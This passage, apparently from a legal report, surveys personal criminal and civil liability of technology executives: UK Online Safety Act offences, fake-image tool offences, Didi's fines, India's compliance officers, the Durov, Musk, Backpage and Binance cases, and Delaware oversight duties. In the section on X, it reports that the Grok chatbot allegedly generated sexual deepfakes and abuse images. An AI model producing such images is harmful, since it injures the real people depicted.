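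The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The larger changes depend on the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), which had passed the Lords and was still before the Commons on 27 November 2026. Parliament has also applied parts of the approach to online safety, where a named manager can be sent to prison.

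## Online safety and data laws that penalise named managers

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services used in Britain to deal with illegal content and to protect children from harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Parliament borrowed the idea of a named senior manager from banking but gave that manager the much smaller job of making sure the company answers Ofcom's questions fully and honestly. Nobody at a social media company has to accept written responsibility for users' safety in the way that Carlos Abarca accepted it for TSB's computer migration.

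If a company disobeys Ofcom on safety, its executives can be liable only under an older British formula, which covers officers who agreed to the company's offence, knowingly ignored it or let it happen through neglect. The law firm RPC explains in *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* that the Act does not impose blanket criminal liability on directors. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since added further offences and penalties.

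| What the company does | When an individual is liable | Maximum penalty for the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores Ofcom's demand for information | The named manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it | A fine |
| Gives Ofcom false or deliberately unreadable information, or destroys what Ofcom asked for | The named manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it | Two years in prison and a fine |
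| Disobeys an Ofcom decision on children's safety, child abuse material or intimate images | An officer consented, connived or was neglectful | Two years in prison and a fine |
| Makes or supplies a tool for faking intimate images | An officer consented or connived | Three years in prison and a fine |
| Leaves illegal weapons content online after a police notice | The company's "content manager" also received the notice | A civil penalty of £10,000 (not in force as of August 2026) |

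### The manager who answers Ofcom's questions

Ofcom can send a company an information notice, a legal demand for documents or answers. Under section 103 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the notice can require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to make sure it complies with the notice. The company chooses the manager and must tell them they have been named.

A senior manager here is someone with a significant role in the company's compliance with the Act, so a company could name its head of compliance instead of its chief executive. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, by contrast, requires a role in running a substantial part of the whole organisation.

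The company commits an offence if it does any of the following:

- fails to comply with the notice;
- gives Ofcom false information, either knowingly or recklessly;
- hands over encrypted information in order to stop Ofcom from understanding it; or
- destroys, alters or hides information in order to keep it from Ofcom.

According to the law firm Kangs Solicitors, a company that does not comply with a notice has a defence if compliance was not reasonably practicable at the time and it has since taken all reasonable steps to comply.

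Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the named manager is also guilty if he or she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence. The manager need not have written the false answer or known it was false. But prosecutors must prove the manager's failure beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the bank regulator had to prove Abarca's failure only on the balance of probabilities.

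Managers have a defence if they did not know that the company had named them, if they took up the job too late to prevent the company from missing Ofcom's deadline, or if they were not senior managers when the company lied or destroyed evidence. They only have to produce some evidence of the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Ignoring a request for information from Ofcom is punishable only by a fine, but the other three offences carry up to two years in prison under section 113 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. These three concern what a regulator was told rather than the harm it was investigating, as did the American prosecutions of Joe Sullivan at Uber and Carrie Tolstedt at Wells Fargo.

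Prosecutors can go to court over an ignored notice only after Ofcom has given the company a provisional finding and then a final decision ordering it to comply, and the company has missed the deadline in that decision. These steps are not needed if the company lied or destroyed evidence.

Ofcom must also choose between fining a company and leaving its manager open to prosecution. Under section 199 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, once Ofcom has fined a company for one of these offences, nobody can prosecute the named manager for failing to prevent it. A fine is easier because it doesn't require a criminal trial, so Ofcom has good reason to choose it. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for not answering its requests. If the site had named a manager, the fine would have protected that person from prosecution for failing to prevent the offence.

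### Consent, connivance or neglect

Section 202 of the Online Safety Act covers almost every offence that a company can commit under the Act. If the company commits one with an officer's consent or connivance, or because of an officer's neglect, the officer is guilty of the same offence. Courts have worked out what the terms mean:

- **Consent** means that the officer knew the facts that made up the offence and agreed to them. The officer need not have known that they were illegal.
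- **Connivance** means that the officer knew what was going on, or deliberately looked away, and let it continue without openly agreeing.
- **Neglect** means that the officer failed to do something the job required. In *R v P* (2007), a workplace safety case, the Court of Appeal held that an officer can be guilty of neglect without knowing of the danger, if the circumstances should have prompted him to ask about it.

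Neglect is the widest of the three, but the prosecution must still prove that the company committed an offence and that it happened because of something this officer failed to do.

An officer is a director, manager, company secretary or someone similar. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a bookshop's assistant general manager under a fire safety law with similar wording, because "manager" meant someone with real power over the company's policy. If courts read the Online Safety Act the same way, section 202 will apply to people near the top of a company, while the person a company names to answer Ofcom's questions can be less senior.

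### When an intimate image stays online

On 19 February 2026 the prime minister announced that platforms would have 48 hours from a report to remove intimate images shared without consent. At first Ofcom was to enforce this with its existing powers under the Online Safety Act, as the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. In April the government added a criminal offence, but news reports disagreed about what the offence was.

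UKTN's *Tech executives to be criminally liable for non-compliance with Ofcom* (2026) reported that executives would be liable if their platforms had no reasonable excuse for failing to remove the images. New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026) also linked liability to missing the 48-hour limit. But Reuters' *UK threatens tech bosses with jail* (2026) reported that executives could face prison if their platforms disobeyed Ofcom's enforcement decisions.

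Reuters was right that the crime was failing to comply with an Ofcom enforcement decision. Baroness Levitt, the minister who presented the change to the House of Lords, said so, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The government caused some of the confusion. The summary at the top of the UK government's *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography* said executives could go to prison if platforms "fail to remove" images, and only the text further down mentioned Ofcom's decisions.

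Suppose a woman reports that a social media site is showing an intimate photograph of her without her consent. Under the law in force since 29 June 2026, an executive could become guilty only after these steps:

1. The site leaves the photograph up for more than 48 hours. Its legal duty is to have proportionate systems designed to remove such images in time, so one missed photograph may not even break the law. The duty also does not apply if the site considers that the photograph is not an intimate image or that the report did not come from the woman or her representative.
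2. Ofcom investigates, gives the company a provisional finding that its systems are inadequate and considers its response.
3. Ofcom issues a confirmation decision, which is its final ruling. The decision sets out what the company must change and labels the relevant instructions as "intimate image content requirements". Ofcom can also fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.
4. The company fails to carry out those instructions and has no reasonable excuse. The company has now committed a crime.
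5. An officer is guilty of the same crime if he or she consented to the failure, connived at it or caused it through neglect.

The offence in section 138 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to the "person to whom a confirmation decision is given", which will normally be the company. Leaving a photograph up, even for months, is not enough on its own to commit the offence. Section 138 does not mention senior managers, so an executive can be liable only as an officer under section 202. A manager named in reply to an information notice has no special responsibility for removing images.

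This arrangement clearly warns executives before they are at personal risk. It also makes a prosecution easier if they ignore the warning, because Ofcom has told the company in writing what to do and by when. A chief executive who read the decision and refused to pay for the changes would have consented to the offence. One who never asked whether staff had made the changes might be guilty of neglect. The FDA's letters to John Park about rats served a similar purpose. But executives have no liability under this offence if their company ignores thousands of reports and then obeys Ofcom just before the deadline.

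The same section makes it a crime to disobey Ofcom's instructions on child sexual abuse material, and on keeping children away from pornography and other harmful content. It does not cover most of the Act's other duties. If a company disobeys a decision about terrorist content, for example, Ofcom can fine it, but neither the company nor its executives commit an offence under section 138.

Section 200 bars prosecutors from charging a company with disobeying a decision if Ofcom has already fined it for that disobedience. The section protects "the person" who paid the penalty but does not mention that person's officers, whereas the rule for information offences expressly protects the named manager. Prosecutors could therefore argue that an executive remains liable after the company has paid, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

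### Fake-image tools and weapons content

An executive can be guilty of one of the new offences even if Ofcom has made no decision. Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people, such as an app that digitally undresses them. A tool counts if, in all the circumstances, a reasonable person would think its maker or supplier intended it for that use. If a company commits the offence, an officer is also guilty if they consented to it or connived in it, but not if they were only neglectful. The company has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool on someone who had not consented.

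This offence matters more to an AI company than the 48-hour duty, because many chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets users talk only to the chatbot, does not search several websites or databases, and does not generate pornography. The 2026 Act lets ministers extend the safety duties to such services. Whether their executives would then risk prosecution depends on which Ofcom powers ministers extend along with the duties.

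Under the weapons provisions in sections 13 to 27 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an individual may have to pay a penalty if one illegal item stays online. This is closer to what the headlines about intimate images described. The police can require a platform or search engine to appoint a content manager, who must live in the UK and play a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. If an officer finds an illegal knife advertisement, for instance, the officer can order both the company and the content manager to have it removed within 48 hours. Either can ask a more senior officer to review the order.

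If the advertisement stays up, the police can fine the company up to £60,000 and the content manager up to £10,000. The section that creates these penalties does not require proof that the manager was at fault, though a paper published by the UK Parliament mentions "various safeguards". The penalties are civil, although the UK government has described the scheme as "personal criminal liability" with a total fine of up to £70,000, which is the sum of the two maximums.

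A company with no suitable manager living in the UK can tell the police this instead of appointing someone, but it must make an appointment if a suitable person appears within the next two years. A foreign platform could therefore avoid the personal penalty by keeping its senior staff out of the UK. A company that falsely states it has no suitable manager could face a £60,000 penalty.

### No prosecutions so far

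No executive appears to have been prosecuted under either Act as of early December 2026. The offences on intimate images and fake-image tools were only five months old by then, and the weapons penalties had not come into force by August. The information offences have been available since early 2024, but Ofcom has preferred to fine companies.

A prosecution for disobeying a decision requires a completed investigation, a final ruling and a company that still refuses to act, so the lack of cases does not show that companies are complying or that prosecutors have lost interest. Most large companies would probably comply with the ruling or challenge it before a prosecution began.

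### Can Britain reach executives who live abroad?

Most large platforms and the people who run them are based in the United States or China. Henrietta Ronson, a partner at the law firm Corker Binning, told New Law Journal that limits on jurisdiction and enforcement would restrict the intimate images offence. She thought it might prove "more symbolic than substantive".

The Online Safety Act applies to officers of foreign companies, but it is difficult to bring them before a British court. Under the extradition treaty between Britain and the United States, the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries. A 2025 American law also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, but the FTC enforces that duty through civil rather than criminal penalties. A Californian chief executive who disobeyed Ofcom would therefore have a strong argument against extradition.

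Ronson also gave the main reply to her own objection. She expected the offence to "drive faster and more robust compliance" because it puts pressure on the people with operational control. An executive may want to visit London, raise money there or avoid being called a fugitive. Boards also dislike even a remote risk of a criminal charge. This is a plausible prediction from a lawyer, but she offered no evidence that any platform had changed its systems.

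A case from Russia offers better evidence that threats to individuals can work. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. The threat worked quickly because the employees were within the government's reach. The case also shows how governments can misuse such threats, since this one had nothing to do with safety.

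The threat of prosecution is likely to be weakest against small sites with no staff, assets or plans in Britain. 4chan refused to pay Ofcom's fine and sued the regulator in an American court. Someone who defies Ofcom so openly is unlikely to worry about a British prosecution unless they intend to travel.

### Proposals in Britain and Spain

The British government has also considered personal penalties in its campaign to stop children from taking, sending or seeing nude images on their phones. Snow (2026) reported in *UK threatens to jail tech execs over kids seeing nudes* on 5 June that executives such as Apple's John Ternus could face prison under a possible new policy. Three days later, the government began negotiating with Apple and Google.

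On 9 September the UK government announced that the two companies had made progress but not enough, and that it would prepare legislation. According to its *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), devices would have to block nude images by default in the camera and in other companies' apps until an adult proved their age. These duties would fall on companies, and the government's principles for the law do not include penalties for executives. The government said it would reconsider the need for a law if the companies solved the problem themselves.

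The June report therefore described a threat rather than a law. That threat may have contributed to the progress Apple and Google made over the summer, but the government was also threatening to regulate the companies themselves, and there is no evidence of which threat mattered more.

On 3 February 2026 Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced a broader proposal, under which executives would face criminal liability if their platforms failed to remove illegal or hateful content. As he described it, an executive could be liable for leaving content up even without first disobeying a regulator. British headlines wrongly described liability for intimate images in the same way. The Spanish proposal does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026.

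Sánchez leads a minority government and needs other parties' votes to pass his plan. The European Union's Digital Services Act also limits the plan. It sets common rules for platforms across the bloc and protects them from liability for users' illegal content that they do not know about. A Spanish offence that ignored this protection would invite a challenge under EU law.

### China's fines on the heads of Didi

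On 21 July 2022 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) over its handling of data. It also fined Cheng Wei, the chairman and chief executive, and Jean Liu, the president, one million yuan each (about $150,000).

The regulator found that Didi had broken laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information over seven years. The company had collected far more data than it needed to arrange journeys, including almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and 107 million records of passengers' faces. The regulator held Cheng and Liu responsible as the people in charge. It did not publish evidence that either had ordered the collection, and because Didi accepted the decision, no court examined what the two knew.

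China's personal information law caps fines on individuals at one million yuan, so neither executive could have found the fine hard to pay. The company's fine was about 8,000 times larger, a far wider gap than the one between TSB's fine and Abarca's. The law also lets regulators temporarily ban responsible managers from senior jobs, but the regulator announced no such ban, and both executives stayed in their posts.

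China avoided the two main obstacles in Britain because Didi's leaders lived in the country and the regulator could fine them without a criminal trial or proof that they had disobeyed an earlier order. But the case is poor evidence that personal fines improve the handling of data, because the regulator's other measures hurt the company much more than the fines on Cheng and Liu. Before fining them, the regulator had opened an investigation days after Didi listed its shares in New York, reportedly against officials' advice, and had removed its app from Chinese app stores.

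### India's local compliance officers

Rules that India issued in February 2021 require social media companies, including foreign ones, to appoint a chief compliance officer if they have more than five million registered users in the country. The officer must be a senior employee who lives in India. He or she can be liable in legal proceedings over users' content for failing to ensure that the company takes the care the rules require, such as removing posts when a court or the government lawfully orders it. The officer has a right to a hearing first, and the possible penalty depends on the law that the content broke.

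Companies had a strong reason to appoint someone, because a platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. Twitter missed the deadline in May 2021, and in July the government told a court that the company had lost this protection. Twitter made a permanent appointment in August.

The rule's effect on individuals is harder to judge. No conviction of a chief compliance officer under it is widely known, but an officer who could face arrest may remove lawful posts to be safe, especially if the complaint comes from the government. Critics call such measures "hostage-taking laws" because a government can pressure a foreign company by threatening its local staff.

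The British weapons scheme shares this weakness, though its £10,000 civil penalty is much milder. A compliance officer in Delhi or a content manager in London is easy to find but may have little say over a product designed in California. French investigators have instead pursued Pavel Durov of Telegram and Elon Musk of X personally.

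## Prosecuting executives for what users do on their platforms

To convict the head of a messaging company when a user sells drugs through its app, prosecutors have to show that the executive also broke the law. They have had more success against executives who profited from an illegal trade or skipped a legally required safeguard than against those who ran ordinary services that some criminals used.

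### Complicity, refusal and missing controls

Prosecutors have used three theories, sometimes in the same case:

- Complicity means knowingly helping someone else commit a crime. The head of the messaging app would be complicit if he or she knew about the drug sales and added a feature to help the dealers.
- An executive can be liable for refusing a lawful demand, for example if the police obtain a valid order for the dealer's account details and the executive decides to ignore it. The prosecution does not have to prove that the executive wanted the drugs sold.
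- An executive can also be liable for failing to run a control that the law requires, such as checking customers' identities. It may not matter whether he or she knew of any particular criminal. The British offence of disobeying Ofcom's safety decisions has a similar basis.

Complicity is the most serious accusation and usually the hardest to prove. Under French law, an accomplice must have knowingly made a crime easier to prepare or commit. *Décryptage des récentes poursuites à l'encontre du fondateur de la messagerie TELEGRAM* (Dufourq, 2024) explains that this normally requires a positive act before or during the crime. In 2018 France's highest criminal court upheld the conviction of a company and its managers who had sold accounting software that let businesses hide revenue and wages. Supplying the software was enough for complicity because it was intended for fraud.

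Doing nothing is not usually complicity, but French courts make an exception for people whose job is to prevent the crime. In a 1971 case, a court held that a customs officer was an accomplice because he let a theft take place on premises he was supposed to guard.

American courts also require more than general awareness that criminals use a service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that Twitter, Facebook and Google had not aided a terrorist attack in Istanbul merely by failing to remove Islamic State's supporters from their platforms.

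### Safe harbours for hosts

Safe harbour laws protect companies that host other people's content. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. It blocks many civil claims and state prosecutions but does not limit federal criminal law. The European Union's protection, now in the Digital Services Act, covers criminal and civil liability, but a host can lose it by failing to act promptly once it knows about illegal content. EU law also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything their users post. Neither safe harbour exempts a company from a valid order for data.

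### Felix Somm and the Google executives

Two early European prosecutions led to convictions that higher courts reversed. Felix Somm ran the German subsidiary of CompuServe, an American online service. CompuServe's customers could read internet discussion groups, some of which contained images of child sexual abuse. After Bavarian police raised the problem in 1995, the parent company blocked more than 200 groups worldwide, but restored most of them a few months later and offered customers filtering software instead.

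In May 1998 a Munich court convicted Somm as an accomplice and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, although the prosecutors had asked for an acquittal by the end of the trial. A higher court acquitted him in November 1999. The discussion groups were on the parent company's computers in the United States, and Somm had no power to remove them.

The Italian case concerned a video of teenagers bullying a disabled boy, which students in Turin uploaded to Google in September 2006. It stayed online for about two months, until the police notified Google. In February 2010 a Milan judge convicted three executives of breaking data protection law: David Drummond, the chief legal officer; Peter Fleischer, who advised on privacy; and George Reyes, a former finance chief. Each received a six-month suspended sentence.

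None of the three Google executives had handled the video. An appeal court acquitted them in December 2012, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals a year later. It ruled that the person who uploads a video is responsible for the personal data in it, and that a host has no general duty to check videos beforehand.

Somm knew about the illegal material but could not remove it. The Google executives did not know about the video, although their company could remove it. To prove complicity, a prosecutor has to find an executive who both knew about the illegal material and had control over it.

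### Diego Dzodan's day in custody

Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, in São Paulo on 1 March 2016. A judge investigating drug trafficking had ordered Facebook to provide messages from WhatsApp, which it owned, and had fined the company for not complying. WhatsApp said it did not have the information and operated separately from Facebook.

An appeal judge released Dzodan the next day, ruling that his detention was unlawful coercion. Dzodan was not a suspect in the drug case, and nobody had shown that he personally could obtain the messages. Like Somm, he was within the authorities' reach but worked for a business whose important technical decisions were made elsewhere.

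### The French case against Pavel Durov

Pavel Durov cannot easily argue that he lacks control over Telegram, a messaging app with more than a billion users that he founded, owns and runs as chief executive. French police arrested him at Le Bourget airport, near Paris, on 24 August 2024. Four days later he was placed under formal investigation. In France, this means a judge has found serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but no decision on a trial has been made. English-language reports often call this being charged, but DW noted that it does not imply guilt or necessarily lead to a trial.

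The investigation covers twelve offences, which Dufourq lists.

| Basis of the accusation | Offences under investigation |
|---|---|
| Complicity in users' crimes | Six: running a platform for illegal transactions, possessing child abuse images, distributing them, drug dealing, supplying hacking tools and organised fraud |
| Refusing a lawful demand | One: withholding information the authorities needed for lawful interceptions |
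| Missing a legal formality | Three: supplying or importing encryption tools without the required declarations |
| Organised crime | Two: criminal conspiracy and money laundering |

The accusation of refusal to cooperate depends largely on correspondence. Telegram apparently disregarded 2,460 French court orders between 2013 and 2024, according to Kolomychenko (2026), in *Russia and the West Want Different Things From Telegram’s Durov*. SpaceDaily reported Durov's statement that the company "has always responded to every legally binding request from France". He told the judges that a French intelligence agent had said Paris was satisfied with Telegram's cooperation, and that other investigators had written to the wrong email addresses. The judges can test this by checking what each order required, where investigators sent it and whether anyone at Telegram read it. They would also need evidence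 that Durov himself knew about the orders or chose to ignore them.

Dufourq explains that even when a French demand for documents is valid, people may withhold them for a legitimate reason, such as the right not to incriminate themselves. French courts have not settled whether protecting users' privacy or free expression can be a legitimate reason, and they would have to weigh that protection against the needs of the investigation. Ignoring a demand without giving a reason would be much harder to defend.

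Dufourq leaves open whether providing a messaging service can amount to criminal complicity when some users misuse it. Telegram differs from the fraudulent accounting software because most people use it lawfully. The customs officer is a closer comparison if Durov had a duty to prevent the crimes, but EU law bans general monitoring, which makes it difficult to impose such a broad duty on him.

Prosecutors would have a better argument if Durov received specific warnings and decided to do nothing. The judges questioned him about this in December 2024, according to eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*. An American child protection group had told investigators that it sent Telegram 400 reports in 2023. Durov acknowledged that Telegram had been in contact with the group. The judges also pressed him on "People Nearby", a feature that showed users who was nearby. Investigators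 suspected that drug dealers and pimps used it to find customers, and Telegram switched it off after his arrest.

Durov replied that in most countries people used the feature for good purposes, and that Telegram removed 15 to 20 million accounts a month. One magistrate answered that France was not unique when it came to crime. Durov admitted that criminal use had grown with the app and said he had "realised the seriousness of all the allegations" only in custody. This helps him a little on the question of what he knew, because it suggests he had not understood the problem earlier. But his explanation will look much less convincing if the prosecution can show that he had read the child protection group's reports.

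### What has happened since Durov's arrest

The court initially set bail at €5 million, barred Durov from leaving France and made him report to a police station twice a week. He received permission to travel to Dubai in March 2025, and in July the court began letting him stay in the United Arab Emirates for up to two weeks at a time. Kolomychenko reports that all restrictions on Durov's movements ended that November.

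Telegram became more cooperative in the meantime. It gave governments far more user data in the second half of 2024, and people working on organised crime cases told AFP that French authorities had noticed an improvement. This suggests that Telegram could have answered more valid orders before his arrest, but it does not settle whether the company ignored any.

AFP's *Telegram's Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025) reported that Durov's lawyers had asked the Paris appeal court to dismiss the case, disputed its constitutionality and sought a ruling from the EU's highest court. In July 2026, judges questioned Durov a fourth time, for more than six hours. Afterwards his lawyers said the investigation had produced no evidence of his involvement in the alleged offences, according to the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва's *Павел Дуров провёл более шести часов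 на допросе в парижском суде*. Most of the evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot check that statement.

On 29 July 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed that Durov remained under formal investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia accuses Telegram CEO Pavel Durov of aiding terrorism* (2026). The investigation was still open in early September. No court had convicted him, and no decision to send him to trial had been reported.

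### Elon Musk, Linda Yaccarino and Grok

The French investigation of X, formerly Twitter, began in January 2025 over suspicions about X's algorithm and the extraction of data. Prosecutors later widened it to include child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial, some of it allegedly produced by Grok, X's AI chatbot. French officers searched the company's Paris office on 3 February 2026.

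Prosecutors then invited Elon Musk, who controls X, and Linda Yaccarino, its former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Neither appeared, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026). The prosecutor's office said their absence would not stop the investigation. Musk had called the case "politically motivated" in July 2025.

The Paris prosecutor's office announced on 7 May that it had opened a judicial investigation, led by investigating judges (Parquet de Paris, 2026). It asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. The judges would first summon them and, if they did not appear, could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation, so Musk could become a formal suspect without going to France.

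The judges do not appear to have placed Musk under formal investigation, which would make him a formal suspect, by late August 2026. Noude reported on 28 August that Johanna Brousse, the head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for this in a forthcoming book. Brousse had also led the investigation of Durov.

X's situation differs from Telegram's because several of the suspected offences concern the company's own conduct. They include collecting personal data unfairly, violating the secrecy of private messages and tampering with the operation of a computer system. Other suspected offences involve Grok. A user may ask it for a sexual image of a real woman, but X's own software makes the image, so the company has a weak claim to be merely hosting someone else's content.

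The safe harbour still matters for users' own posts. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) repeated unconfirmed reports that magistrates might treat X as a co-author of its users' offences instead of a host. That would break with a long-standing principle of French and EU law. The prosecutor's statement in May did not mention that possibility.

None of this shows what Musk or Yaccarino did personally. Prosecutors summoned them as the people who managed X in practice and in law, but holding those positions does not make someone an accomplice. A strong case against Musk would need evidence that he approved a Grok feature knowing it would produce illegal images, or refused to switch it off after learning that it had. Yaccarino left in July 2025, months before the public outcry over Grok's sexual deepfakes, so it is hard to see how she could be responsible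 for images made after she left.

Fortune (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the US Justice Department had refused to assist the French investigation. French prosecutors had separately told American authorities they suspected that someone had stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and its sister company xAI before a stock market listing. This suspected financial crime has not led to any known charge against Musk.

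### Backpage and the limits of complicity in the United States

American prosecutors have taken platform executives to trial, with mixed results. Backpage was a classified advertising site that earned most of its money from adult advertisements, many of them for prostitution. Michael Lacey and James Larkin founded it with Carl Ferrer, who became its chief executive. Federal agents shut the site down in April 2018. Section 230 could not block the case because the charges were for federal crimes, mainly facilitating prostitution and laundering the proceeds.

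A US Senate investigation had found that Backpage removed words suggesting prostitution or underage girls from advertisements before publishing them. This was the kind of positive act missing in the Google case. Ferrer pleaded guilty and testified against his former partners.

Their first trial, in 2021, ended early because the judge thought the prosecution had said too much about child sex trafficking, which was not among the charges. Larkin killed himself shortly before the second trial. In November 2023 the jury convicted Lacey on only one count, laundering money by sending $16.5 million to a bank in Hungary. It acquitted him on another count and could not agree on 84 more. The judge later threw out 50 of those 84 for lack of evidence.

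Lacey received five years in prison and a $3 million fine in August 2024. Two other executives, Scott Spear and John Brunst, received ten years each after being convicted on many more counts. All three appealed. Even at a company whose business depended on illegal advertisements, prosecutors struggled to connect a founder to specific ads, and they had more success with the executives who handled operations and money.

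### Changpeng Zhao's plea and pardon

Prosecutors avoided this difficulty in their case against Changpeng Zhao, founder and chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. American law requires such exchanges to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Binance let many customers trade without proper checks and failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions, some of them linked to terrorist groups, ransomware and child abuse.

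Zhao pleaded guilty in November 2023 to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. He did not admit laundering money, although Dufourq describes the conviction as one for money laundering. Prosecutors had to show that Zhao deliberately left out the required controls, not that he knew about a particular criminal's transfer. He had told staff that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

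Zhao resigned, agreed to pay a $50 million fine and served four months in prison in 2024, although prosecutors had asked for three years. Binance agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. The White House said the Biden administration had prosecuted him as part of a "war on cryptocurrency", while critics pointed to Binance's business links with the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Zhao had already served his sentence by then, and no court had found that his conviction was wrong.

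Most social media companies have no equivalent duty to check who their users are or report all suspicious activity. When the judges asked Durov whether Telegram verified identities, he said it did not and that he thought other messaging services didn't either. A prosecutor could not charge him with Zhao's offence unless a legislature first required messaging apps to have a programme for checking users and reporting suspicious activity.

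### Can governments use these powers to take executives hostage?

Governments can use the power to arrest executives to pressure companies to censor content or hand over private data, and the same objection applies to India's rules on compliance officers. Russia's treatment of Durov is a clear example. On 29 July 2026 its security service, the FSB, charged him with aiding terrorism, which can carry a life sentence, and said it was putting him on international wanted lists.

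The FSB accuses Telegram of refusing to delete channels that Ukrainian intelligence uses to organise sabotage and murder, according to Meduza's *Russia accuses Telegram founder Pavel Durov of aiding terrorism* (2026). It says recruiters found young Russians through a dating chatbot on the app, and that 46 of the chatbot's users, aged 12 to 22, had been detained over the past year. In documents reported earlier by The Moscow Times (2026), the FSB also complained that Telegram would not provide encryption keys to read suspects' messages.

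Russia, like France, accuses Durov of tolerating crime on Telegram and refusing to help investigators. Yet in 2024 the Kremlin mocked France's reasoning, when Vladimir Putin's spokesman said terrorists also use cars and asked why nobody arrested the heads of Renault and Citroën.

Russia's past demands suggest another motive. IntelliNews' *Russia puts Telegram founder Pavel Durov on international wanted list* reports that Durov refused to close protesters' pages on his earlier social network, VKontakte, in 2011 and 2012, and later refused to give the FSB data on Ukrainian activists. In 2017 a Russian official promised that adding Telegram to a government register would not give the state access to users' messages. Less than two months later, the FSB demanded the means to decode them. The FSB told a court that it wanted only the messages of suspects in a bombing, but the demand Durov published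 was much broader.

Kolomychenko argues that France wants to establish a platform's legal duties, while Russia wants complete control of Telegram. Supporters of prosecution can build on this distinction, because an independent court can check whether an order names a suspect, whether the law authorises it and whether the company had a fair chance to object. Refusing an order for a suspected child abuser's account details is different from refusing to identify everyone who joined a protest. Dufourq similarly says that limits on privacy and free speech are more troubling if a police state seeks data for political ends.

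This is a good reply where courts are independent, but a correct ruling can come late. Dzodan's took a day, Somm's took about a year and a half, and the Google executives waited almost three years for their acquittals. France restricted Durov's movements for over a year without any finding of guilt, and Telegram changed its practices during that time. An executive can therefore face great pressure to give in long before a court decides whether the government was right.

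In September 2025 Durov claimed that, while he was unable to leave France, French intelligence had asked him through an intermediary to remove Moldovan political channels and offered to speak well of him to the judge in return. He had earlier accused France of asking him to silence conservative channels in Romania, which the French foreign intelligence service denied. He has published no proof of either request. Offering to help with a criminal case in return for censorship would be an abuse even if the case itself were sound.

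Governments can reduce the risk by arresting executives only after a court has confirmed the order and the company has had a chance to appeal. They can also take action against the company alone. Australia's online safety regulator took Telegram to court in July 2026 for allegedly failing to remove terrorist material, without seeking criminal charges against Durov or any other executive.

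## Failing to oversee, and who pays in the end

Shareholders can sue a company's leaders for letting it break the law, even if no prosecutor or regulator has accused those leaders of anything. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US technology companies, directors and officers owe their company a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to act on the warnings it produces. Shareholders enforce this duty through derivative suits, which they bring on the company's behalf. Some of these suits have ended in very large settlements, but insurers have usually paid them.

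### From Caremark to McDonald's

Lawyers often call this the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main court for company cases, approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. But he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system. An earlier ruling had required directors to look for wrongdoing only once something made them suspicious.

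Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors break the duty if they do either of the following:

- make no good-faith attempt to set up a reporting system; or
- have a system but consciously ignore the warnings, or "red flags", that come out of it.

The bank's directors won because it had a reporting system, even though the system had failed.

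*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders could sometimes get past this defence. Listeria in Blue Bell ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received alarming test results for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Routine government inspections and managers' general reports on operations did not count as a system of board oversight.

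In January 2023, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers who do not sit on the board. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, had let sexual harassment spread through the company and had harassed employees himself. The warning signs included two rounds of coordinated complaints to the federal employment regulator and a walkout in 30 cities.

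Laster held that officers must watch for red flags in their own area and either deal with them or report them upwards. An officer who sees credible evidence of lawbreaking elsewhere in the company cannot dismiss it as someone else's job. A technology company's head of safety or security could therefore be liable without being a director.

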